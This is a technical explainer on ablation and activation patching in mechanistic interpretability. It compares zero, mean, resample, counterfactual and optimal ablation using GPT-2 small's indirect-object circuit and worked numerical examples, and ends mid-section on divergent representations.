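# How much an ablation removes: measuring the strength of causal interventions on neural networks

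## What it means to remove part of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of a neural network produce its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes some internal quantity while the network runs and measures how the output changes. The standard intervention is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the activation of one part of the network (the vector of numbers that part computes on a given input) to remove that part's contribution. If the network then fails at a task it could do before, the part presumably mattered for that task, but it is harder to determine how much.

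### The forward pass of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. One run of this computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

Most interpretability work relies on a description of the forward pass from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,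 write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of block in each layer.

The first kind, the attention layer, consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of information from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. The second kind, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the longer vector are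 called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares newer models that have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in total, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

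The running sum makes ablation easy to carry out. Each component contributes its own term, so a researcher can swap one term and leave the others as they were. But every later component takes the altered sum as its input, so the terms those components contribute may change too. Before each block, the model also rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole stream (layer normalisation). Barez and colleagues leave this step out of the formula, as most authors do, reasoning that for a fixed input it only reweights the terms. An ablation changes the stream, however, so it can change the weight of terms that the researcher never touched.

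### The indirect object task

The example that recurs throughout this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as

"When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"

The expected next token is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S), and its two occurrences are called S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates and used only one-token names, so that each role falls at the same position in matched prompts.

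They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, and their account has three main steps. Some heads are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. A second group, the S-Inhibition heads, carries that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes a third group, the Name Mover heads, attend less to "John". The Name Mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

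A circuit, like this one, is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The rest of the model is the circuit's complement.

### Nodes, edges and positions

Write M(x) for the output of model M on input x, and a(x) for the activation of component a on that input. Then

M(x; do(a := v))

is the output when the model runs on x as usual, except that the researcher sets a to the value v and lets everything downstream recompute. The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference, where it separates forcing a variable to a value from merely observing it there. Notation varies between papers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write M(x | do(a = ã)), and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the component in a subscript, but the operation is the same. The value v can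 be zero, an average, or an activation from another prompt.

The formula doesn't specify where the replacement takes effect. Researchers usually picture the model as a graph whose nodes are components. Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so an edge runs from each component to every later one that takes the stream as input, even many layers later. Replacing a node changes a component's whole output, and all later components receive the new value. Replacing the edge from a to b changes only what b receives from a. If h is the stream that b would normally receive, the researcher gives b the input h − a(x) + v, while every other later component still receives a(x). Any resulting change in b's output then passes to later components as usual.

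Whether we replace whole nodes or single connections matters when two components act on the same output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two such cases. In the first, A affects the output C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B boosts or dampens the signal depending on A. Replacing whole nodes gives the same result in both cases. Replacing single connections distinguishes them, because the direct connection from A to C has an effect only in the second.

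A researcher also has to choose the token positions at which to intervene on a head. The running prompt has 13 tokens, and each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small produces an output at every token, so there are 1,872 possible places to intervene. Most heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit belong to it only at particular positions. The circuit includes 26 heads, or 18% of the total, but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs.

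Ignoring position can also distort the results. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that an edge may help the answer at one position and hurt it at another, so the two effects cancel when added up. They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task with and without this cancellation. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% between rankings that used a single method on different samples of the data. Recent work still often makes one decision per edge for all positions; *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does so and leaves position-aware discovery to future research.

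### One experiment in three runs

In activation patching, the replacement value v is the component's activation on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes it as using two prompts and three forward passes. An experiment by Wang and colleagues on the four S-Inhibition heads illustrates each pass.

In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean input x, here the prompt about John and Mary, and records the output. The logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 3.55 on average over many prompts of this form.

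The corrupted run uses a corrupted input x′, a closely matched prompt on which the behaviour differs. In this experiment, x′ is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for". The subject of the second clause has changed, so the right answer is now "John". The researcher saves the activations a(x′) of the four heads.

For the patched run, the researcher gives the model the clean prompt again but overwrites the four heads with their saved values, and computes M(x; do(a := a(x′))). The gap between the names falls from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favours "John" even though the prompt has not changed. The signal from the four heads marks "Mary" as the repeated name, and the Name Mover heads copy "John" instead.

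A researcher can also run the experiment in the other direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put clean activations into the corrupted run and measure how much of the correct behaviour returns. The two directions support different conclusions.

In either direction, patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a name, so a component that signals "a name comes next" should have much the same activation in each, and patching it will have little effect. A different partner prompt exposes different components. Wang and colleagues also used sentences with three unrelated names, such as, in Miller and colleagues' version, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in that sentence, so the comparison also exposes components that respond to repetition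 itself.

### Measuring the effect

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a researcher has to reduce these probabilities to one number before reporting a "drop". Four measures are common.

| Measure | Definition on the running example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which the correct name is the model's top prediction |
| Log-probability | log p(Mary) |
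| Logit difference | logit(Mary) − logit(John), which equals log p(Mary) − log p(John) |
| KL divergence | Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)] over all tokens w, with p from the clean run and q from the patched run |

Different metrics can give quite different impressions of the same model. On IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other name, and that it ranks the correct name above the other on 99.3% of prompts. The mean probability of the correct name is only 49%, however, because many other words could follow "for". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, as one would expect if a prompt counts as correct only when the correct name ranks above every other token in the vocabulary, not only the other name.

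Accuracy is easy to understand but coarse. Several components usually contribute to an answer, so removing one may shift the logits substantially without changing the top prediction on any prompt. Another component with a small effect may appear solely responsible because removing it happens to change the top prediction. Log-probability changes continuously, but it levels off once the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. It also cannot distinguish a component that raises the logit for "Mary" from one that raises the logits for names in general.

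Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add to the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of the stream, so a component's contribution to the logit difference depends relatively little on what the other components do. Its effect on a probability depends more on them. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference, which is usually what the researcher wants. But the difference can change because of either name. In a corrupted run the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Researchers can guard against this by checking the two logits separately.

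KL divergence compares the full output distributions. It is zero only when they are identical and increases as they diverge, even if the change improves performance. This is useful because some heads push the output away from the correct answer, and a circuit that omits them can get a misleadingly good logit difference. However, KL divergence also measures changes unrelated to the task.

Researchers often rescale the raw figure. Zhang and Nanda divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means the corrupted level and 1 the clean level. The same rescaling works for the S-Inhibition experiment. The corrupted prompt is the clean one with the names' roles swapped, so its logit difference should be about −3.55, and the patch therefore covered about 95% of the distance between the two runs.

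### Why a drop needs a scale

The effect of patching the four S-Inhibition heads depends on which prompts supply the replacement, so the drop of 6.71, from 3.55 to −3.16, is not a general measure of the heads' importance. Wang and colleagues also patched the same heads from other prompts. When the replacement came from sentences with new names in the same arrangement ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Gary bought flowers for"), the logit difference fell only to 2.45, a drop of 1.10. When it came from sentences that only exchanged the first two names ("When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for"), the logit difference fell to −0.99, even though the correct answer to that sentence is still "Mary". The heads mainly carry information about the position of the repeated name, and exchanging the first two names makes that information wrong for the original sentence.

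The drop thus varied sixfold even though the heads, the clean prompts and the measure stayed the same. Li and Janson, who define a component's importance as the gap in performance with and without it, give a general reason why this can happen. A replacement value can remove information the model needs, but it can also add misleading information. Li and Subramani add that removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, so removing even parts with no special connection to the task should do some damage. The size of a drop therefore depends on both what the component did and how severely the researcher's intervention disturbed the model.

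## Zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation

The expression M(x; do(a := v)) leaves the replacement value v open, and researchers commonly fill it in one of four ways. A made-up component shows how they differ. Suppose that every prompt calls for either "Mary" or "John", and that the component outputs a single number,

a(x) = 3 + s(x).

The 3 is a constant signal that a name comes next. The term s(x) is +1 if the name is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John". The component outputs 4 on the clean prompt, where "Mary" is correct, and 2 on the corrupted prompt, where the names have swapped roles.

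### The replacement values

Zero ablation sets v = 0, which deletes both the name signal and the constant. If a later component promotes names only when it receives at least 1, it stays inactive, and the model may not produce a name at all. The researcher would then measure a large effect without learning whether the ablated component helps choose between Mary and John. The ablated component also never outputs zero, so later layers may receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

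Mean ablation sets v = E[a(X′)], the average over a stated set of inputs X′. If "Mary" is the correct answer for half of those inputs, the average is 3, which keeps the constant but removes the name signal. The component never outputs exactly 3 either, but 3 is much closer to its usual values than 0 is.

Resample ablation sets v = a(X′) for a single input X′ drawn independently of x. The result is 2 or 4 with equal probability. Both are ordinary outputs and keep the constant, but half of the draws change nothing and the other half insert the signal for "John", so researchers average over many runs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares each head's effect in two states of the model, using the same randomly drawn replacement for a head in both states so that random sampling cannot create a difference between them.

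Counterfactual ablation sets v = a(x′), where x′ is the corrupted partner of x. Here v is always 2, because the constant stays and the signal for the wrong name replaces the signal for the right one. Some researchers, including Heimersheim and Nanda, also call this resample ablation, so readers have to check whether the replacement came from a paired prompt or a random one. Wang and colleagues used a variant, counterfactual mean ablation, which sets v to the component's average output over many corrupted prompts.

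| Ablation | Value replacing 4 | Signal that a name comes next | Signal for which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Deleted | Deleted |
| Mean, balanced prompts | 3 | Kept | Deleted |
| Resample | 2 or 4 | Kept | Random |
| Counterfactual | 2 | Kept | Reversed |

With Gaussian noise, the researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as the second "John", and the model computes v from them, so the researcher doesn't choose it. Zhang and Nanda scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Our component might then output 3.2, or 7, or −1. The noise obscures which name the token was, may also obscure that it was a name, and adds patterns that no real text produces. Researchers have mostly used noise to create a corrupted run and then patched clean activations into it.

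Even zero ablation requires choosing where to write the zeros. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers. The attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the multiplication removes only that head. After the multiplication, every entry of the vector mixes all 12 heads, so zeroing the same 64 positions removes part of each head's output. Zeroing after the projection is an easy mistake to make in code, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) measures how much it changes the results. On a copying task in a model with 144 heads, the effects from the two versions were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

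### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input x, and partial if it can depend on x. Zero and mean ablation are total because their replacement values are constants. Resample ablation is also total because its replacement value is drawn independently of x. Counterfactual ablation is partial because its replacement value comes from a prompt that the researcher builds from x.

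In the made-up example, this dependence is as strong as it could be. The replacement is 2 exactly when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 exactly when it is "John", so it still contains all the information about the name, with the sign reversed. In their own IOI experiments, Li and Janson instead replaced the names with random ones, which removes the information about the original names but preserves the sentence template.

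Adding noise is partial too, since the noisy vector still contains the original, and so is scaling an activation down. Halving our component's output turns 4 into 2 and 2 into 1, which leaves the two names distinguishable. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares halving with zeroing on a small group of attention heads in Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, zeroing the heads raised the score from 30.0% to 36.6%, while halving them lowered it to 20.0%. On the 2025 contest, both interventions raised the score. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a few answers account for these differences. Still, halving may not simply be a milder form of zeroing.

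Whether a partial ablation is good enough depends on the question. Li and Janson want to know how well the model could perform without a component, so the replacement should carry no information about the input. A researcher who wants to know whether a head carries the identity of the name has good reason to keep everything else the same. Li and Janson accept that counterfactual ablation, where possible, may be the best of the earlier methods for measuring lost information, because a partner prompt that shares most of its tokens with the original gives values that fit the rest of the computation. They object mainly on practical grounds, since researchers have to design new partner prompts for every task, the prompts have to match almost token for token, and some tasks may have no suitable partner. Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that harms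 the model's performance least.

### Choosing the reference inputs

A mean or resampled value also depends on the inputs it comes from. If "Mary" is the correct next word in three quarters of the reference prompts, our component's mean is 3.5, and mean ablation pushes every run slightly towards "Mary". If the researcher instead averages over ordinary text, where a name comes next at one position in twenty and the component outputs 0 everywhere else, the mean is about 0.15, and mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation.

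Published practice varies a good deal:

- Li and Subramani average over the corrupted inputs of the target task, separately at each token position.
- The experimenters in *Conditional Co-Ablation* pool all positions of 96 IOI prompts.
- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, takes its means from the source language.
- *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) takes them from the last tokens of grammatical sentences.

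These means preserve different information. For example, a separate mean for each position preserves the component's average output at that position, which a mean pooled across positions does not. The term "mean ablation" alone therefore leaves part of the intervention undefined.

In counterfactual ablation, the choice of partner determines which components the ablation locates, as the different partners for the IOI prompt showed. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while using activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates those that register the language.

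### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda published the first systematic comparison of corruption methods in 2023. The year before, Meng and colleagues had studied how GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, restored clean MLP activations a few layers at a time, and found that the effect of restoring them was concentrated in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated this on 145 pairs of facts, once with noise and once by swapping in another subject of the same length, such as "The Colosseum". The swap produces the kind of corrupted prompt that counterfactual ablation uses, but this experiment puts clean activations into the corrupted run.

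There was a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with token replacement. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the clearer result.

On the IOI task, they corrupted the second occurrence of the subject and restored one head at a time, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects in probability, token replacement detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads and one of the three Name Movers. Noise detected two S-Inhibition heads and no Name Movers, but it found a head that detects duplicate names, which token replacement missed. Noise also made one helpful head, in the model's first layer, appear to harm performance.

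Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states it never encounters on real text, and the Name Movers' attention supports this. On clean prompts, these heads give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, they show the same pattern with the names exchanged, as expected. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the clean S-Inhibition activations brought the logit difference all the way back after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean level) but only about halfway back after noise (0.49). So noise had disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not claim that earlier results from noise were illusory.

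Zhang and Nanda also examined restoring several layers at once. The peaks described above came from restoring windows of five adjacent MLP layers. When they restored one layer at a time, the peak in the middle layers was weak, and the single-layer effects added up to less than the effect of the window. Using noise and measuring in probability, as Meng and colleagues had, they found that the window's peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. They suggest two possible reasons, that restoring a whole window prevents corrupted information from re-entering through the layers in between, and that several layers may together perform a step that none can do alone. The choice of metric could add to the gap, since effects on a probability aren't additive, but the window's effect typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across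 both metrics and both kinds of corruption. A high peak from a window is therefore evidence about the window as a whole, not about the layer at its centre.

Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist. In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda reported that noise was no longer commonly used, partly because the results are so sensitive to its level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. *Conditional Co-Ablation* has since used a milder form of Gaussian noise. It replaces a head's activation with a random draw that has the same mean and standard deviation as the head's usual values, which makes it a total ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. The ranking scored 0.699 with this noise and 0.691 with resampling, compared with 0.753 for the mean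 and 0.603 for zero. This is one task in one small model, but it suggests that the problem in the earlier experiments was not randomness but noise on the embeddings that was too large and entered too early.

### Zero and mean ablation side by side

Zero ablation has the weakest theoretical support of the four methods but is still common, so it matters how often its results differ from those of the others. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, identified five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B as important for mathematics, then ablated them together.

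| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 40.6 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model's normal accuracy on GSM8K is 78.5%, so zero and mean ablation each remove about half of it. Mean ablation keeps the heads' constant output, so most of the damage must come from losing the part that varies with the input. The gap of about 4 points between the two ablations is too small to interpret, given standard deviations of 6 to 7 points across runs. Some of the gap could also be a selection effect, because Bair and colleagues found the heads by zeroing random subsets and estimating from the results which heads mattered, which favours heads for which zero happens to be a particularly bad value.

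*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* helps to explain when zero and mean ablation agree. In each of seven models, the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon were ablated, and this was repeated for 67 phenomena. In five of the models (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. The average activations in those models were between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, so the two methods inserted almost the same value. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero.

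This is a problem for the early literature, much of which uses GPT-2. Li and Janson ranked the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small by their importance on IOI and compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. Zero ablation was the clear outlier, with a rank correlation of 0.590, compared with 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.833 for the counterfactual mean.

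Zero and mean ablation agree more closely in newer models. Li and Subramani, who describe zero as an arbitrary value, repeated their zero-ablation experiments using mean ablation on five models and six tasks. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for single neurons. Their conclusions held under both methods.

How closely the ablation methods agree may also depend on how much of the model the researcher replaces. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and traced the components behind individual predictions. Replacing those components with zeros changed 81% of predictions, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. When he kept those components and replaced everything else, the share of predictions that stayed the same ranged from 33% with zeros to 3%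 with resampling.

### When the methods should agree

Zero and mean ablation should give similar results if a component's average output is small compared with its variation, or if nothing downstream depends on that average. A researcher can measure the average before running any ablation. If zero ablation does far more damage than mean ablation, something downstream probably depends on the average, such as a later component that needs it to stay active.

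The measured effects of mean and resample ablation depend on the metric as well as the component. Suppose that our component alone determines the choice between the names, and that the logit difference is d = 3s. On the clean prompt, d is 3. Mean ablation gives 0, and resampling gives 3 or −3, which also averages 0, so the two methods agree on this metric. They disagree on the loss, which is the negative log-probability of "Mary". For a choice between two names, this is log(1 + e^(−d)). The clean loss is 0.05. Mean ablation raises it to 0.69, and resampling raises it to an average of (0.05 + 3.05)/2 = 1.55. Resampling gives the higher average because the loss is convex in d, so moving d from 0 to −3 raises the loss more than moving it from 0 to 3 lowers it. Counterfactual ablation inserts the wrong name every time and gives 3.05. Zero ablation gives 0.69, the same as mean ablation, but only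 because the constant doesn't affect this choice.

Zero ablation needs no reference data and corresponds to deleting the component, so it is convenient for screening hundreds of heads or estimating the effect of pruning. The mean is a better default where averages are far from zero, as in GPT-2, provided that the researcher states the reference set. Resampling inserts only values that the component actually produces, but it introduces random variation and some misleading signals. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer paired prompts to both zeros and means, because the pair determines which property changes and the patched values tend to stay closer to what the model normally computes. Their argument is persuasive for a narrow question, such as which heads carry the name. For a broad ability like solving word problems, the right partner prompt is much harder to choose, and Bair and colleagues' comparison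 of zero with the mean is a more realistic check.

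## Harm from lost information and harm from the replacement value

Mean ablation of our made-up component raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.69. Resampling removes the same information but raised the loss to 1.55. Li and Janson explain such differences by dividing the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing.

### Deletion and spoofing

Deletion is the harm from losing information about the input that later components would have used. Spoofing is the harm from misleading information in the replacement value. After mean ablation, the made-up model has no information favoring either name, so its loss is 0.69, the same as for guessing between the two with equal probability. The rise of 0.64 therefore comes entirely from deletion. Resampling deletes the same information, but half of its draws also insert the signal for the wrong name, and this spoofing adds another 0.86 to the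 loss.

Spoofing can happen in two ways. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different but ordinary one, as when the component's output represents "John" and later layers compute as if that were the name in the input. Alternatively, the replacement may contradict information about the input that the untouched components still carry. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their outputs may become incoherent.

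Researchers often worry that an ablation puts the model "out of distribution", meaning in a state that no real input produces. Li and Janson consider this criterion too coarse. A resampled value is an ordinary output of the component, yet it can still make the model respond as if it had received a different input. An unusual value does no spoofing if later components respond to it as they would have to the original. Moreover, a network's activations nearly determine one another, so almost any intervention creates a combination the model has never processed.

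### The constant that does the least harm

Replacing a component's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input removes all the information the output carried about that input. If two such replacements do different amounts of damage, the difference must come from the replacement values, because both remove the same information. Li and Janson therefore measure a component's importance using the input-independent replacement that does the least damage.

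Let g(v) be the average loss when the researcher inserts the same value v on every task input X:

g(v) = E[ L( M(X; do(a := v)), M(X) ) ].

The loss L compares the ablated model's output with the full model's output. Li and Janson use KL divergence, so the full model has zero loss and g(v) is the entire increase in loss caused by the ablation. Optimal ablation inserts v*, the value that minimises g(v).

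The proof that no total ablation gives a smaller gap takes four steps:

1. A total ablation inserts some value V, possibly random, that is independent of X.
2. Its gap is an average over both X and V, and we can take the average over X first, separately for each value v that V can take.
3. Because V is independent of X, knowing that V = v tells us nothing about X. The inner average is therefore g(v), and the whole gap is E[g(V)].
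4. By definition g(v) ≥ g(v*) for every v, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value it includes. So E[g(V)] ≥ g(v*).

With the made-up component, for example, inserting 4 on every prompt gives a loss of 0.05 when "Mary" is correct and 3.05 when "John" is, which averages 1.55. Inserting 2 gives the same average, so resampling, which inserts 2 or 4 at random, also gives 1.55. Inserting 3 gives 0.69. Step 3 fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement depends on the input, so a counterfactual gap can in principle be smaller than the optimal one.

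In this example the best constant is the mean. Li and Janson show that the mean is always best if the output is linear in the component's activation and the loss is squared error, under some independence assumptions. Real networks are not linear. Suppose a component outputs 2 on nine prompts in ten and 12 on the tenth, and a later component switches on when that output is above 2.5. The mean is 3, so mean ablation switches the later component on for every prompt. Inserting 2 instead changes nothing on nine prompts in ten.

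No formula gives v* for a real model, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They freeze the model's weights and start v at the component's mean over the task inputs. They run a small batch of prompts with v inserted, compute how the loss would change with each entry of v, move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. In the experiments on single components, they fit a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. They insert a head's constant before the output projection, so that it can only reach the parts of the residual stream that the head can write to. The search may not find the best constant, which would make the measured gap somewhat too large.

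### Results in GPT-2

Li and Janson also included optimal ablation in their comparison of ablation methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The table gives the loss gaps over all 156 heads and MLP blocks.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
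| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation could be avoided without restoring any information about the input. Optimal ablation also ranks the components most like counterfactual ablation does, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.833 for the next best method. Li and Janson take this as a good sign because they consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier estimate of the effect of deleting a component.

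The median component's optimal gap is 88.9% of its counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is only 12% of the average counterfactual gap. A few components with large counterfactual gaps must therefore have far smaller optimal gaps. Optimal and counterfactual ablation roughly agree on components that matter little, but they differ widely on the size of the effect for the components where counterfactual ablation does the most damage. Either the random names that Li and Janson used as counterfactuals cause a lot of spoofing in those components, or the fitted constants do more than withhold information.

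They also used optimal ablation to search for circuits. They represented GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges and used gradient descent to select which edges to keep while fitting the constants that replace the rest. They then repeated the search with other ablation methods. At 1,000 edges, the circuit found with optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the one found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling.

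The circuits that researchers had worked out by hand also compared better with those found by search under optimal ablation. Under the other ablation methods, the search found IOI circuits with fewer edges than the manual one and a loss 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. On a task where the model must name a year later than a given one, the reductions were 70–84% under the other methods and 42% under optimal ablation. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important parts, because they rest on a detailed understanding of the model. If so, their poor scores under the other methods come largely from spoofing by the ablated components outside the circuit.

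In a third experiment, Li and Janson revisited Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. The probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise, which leaves some information about the subject intact. They then restored the outputs of five adjacent attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

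The constant thus gives a sharper picture, but its peak is high partly because Li and Janson fitted the constant to minimise the probability still missing after the restoration, which favours high recovery. The low values in the middle layers are more convincing because the fitting favoured high recovery there too. Li and Janson tested both methods on prompts they had not used for fitting.

Finally, they tested how early in GPT-2 XL the last token's position holds all the information needed for the prediction. They replaced the output of every attention layer after a chosen point with a fitted constant, so that no more information could arrive from other positions, and compared the resulting predictions with the originals. When the chosen point was about layer 35 of 48 or later, the loss was below 0.01. The tuned lens, an earlier method that predicts the final state of the residual stream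 with a fitted linear map, did not reach a loss that low even at the last layer.

### Absence or a good default

The proof shows that v* does the least damage, but not that it is neutral. Li and Janson attribute all damage above the optimal gap to spoofing, which is fair if the best constant only withholds information. But a constant fitted to a task can also supply a good guess. In the example with outputs of 2 and 12, the best constant is the component's most common output. If "Mary" were the right answer to 90% of the IOI prompts, the fitted constant would make the model more likely to answer "Mary", and a component that the model relied on for every answer would look fairly unimportant.

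With balanced prompts, a constant cannot favour the right name, because it is the same for every prompt, but it can still convey what all the prompts have in common. In our made-up component, optimal ablation keeps the constant signal that a name comes next. A component that only sent this signal would have an optimal gap of zero, because Li and Janson's definition concerns only information about the particular input. A researcher who wants to know why the model produces a name at all would have to fit the constant on a wider range of text or use another ablation.

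The concern is greater for circuits, where the search fits constants for all the ablated components together. With 64 numbers for each head and 768 for each MLP block, GPT-2 small has more than 18,000 numbers to adjust. Li and Janson acknowledge that the fitted constants may elicit mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. But on IOI, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over the copying when the Name Mover heads are ablated, so at least some spare mechanisms exist. The result at 1,000 edges therefore shows that a small set of connections can do the task with the help of fitted constants, but it does not show that the model normally does it that way. One check would be to fit constants around a circuit with no known connection to the task. If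 that circuit also performed well, it would suggest that much of the performance comes from the constants.

Training with dropout can give the model a roughly neutral value. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so the model learns to treat zero as "no information", and zero ablation then measures deletion accurately. Li and Janson mention this option but reject it for interpretability because retraining changes the model under study and encourages it to spread each computation over many components.

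Even with a perfectly neutral constant, the smallest possible damage is useful for only some purposes. It is the right measure for an engineer who wants to prune a component and keep performance high. It can also show that a component matters, because a large optimal gap means that the search found no constant that could replace it. A small gap is harder to interpret. If two heads carry the same information, the model may do well when either one is removed, even though it normally uses both. A single constant also can't show what information a component carries. To study that, Li and Janson suggest fitting several constants and using whichever works best on each input. If a few constants close the gap, the component's output acts as a choice among a few categories.

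### Activations that the model never produces

If almost any intervention creates an unfamiliar combination of activations, researchers need to know when this matters. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations the model produces on natural inputs.

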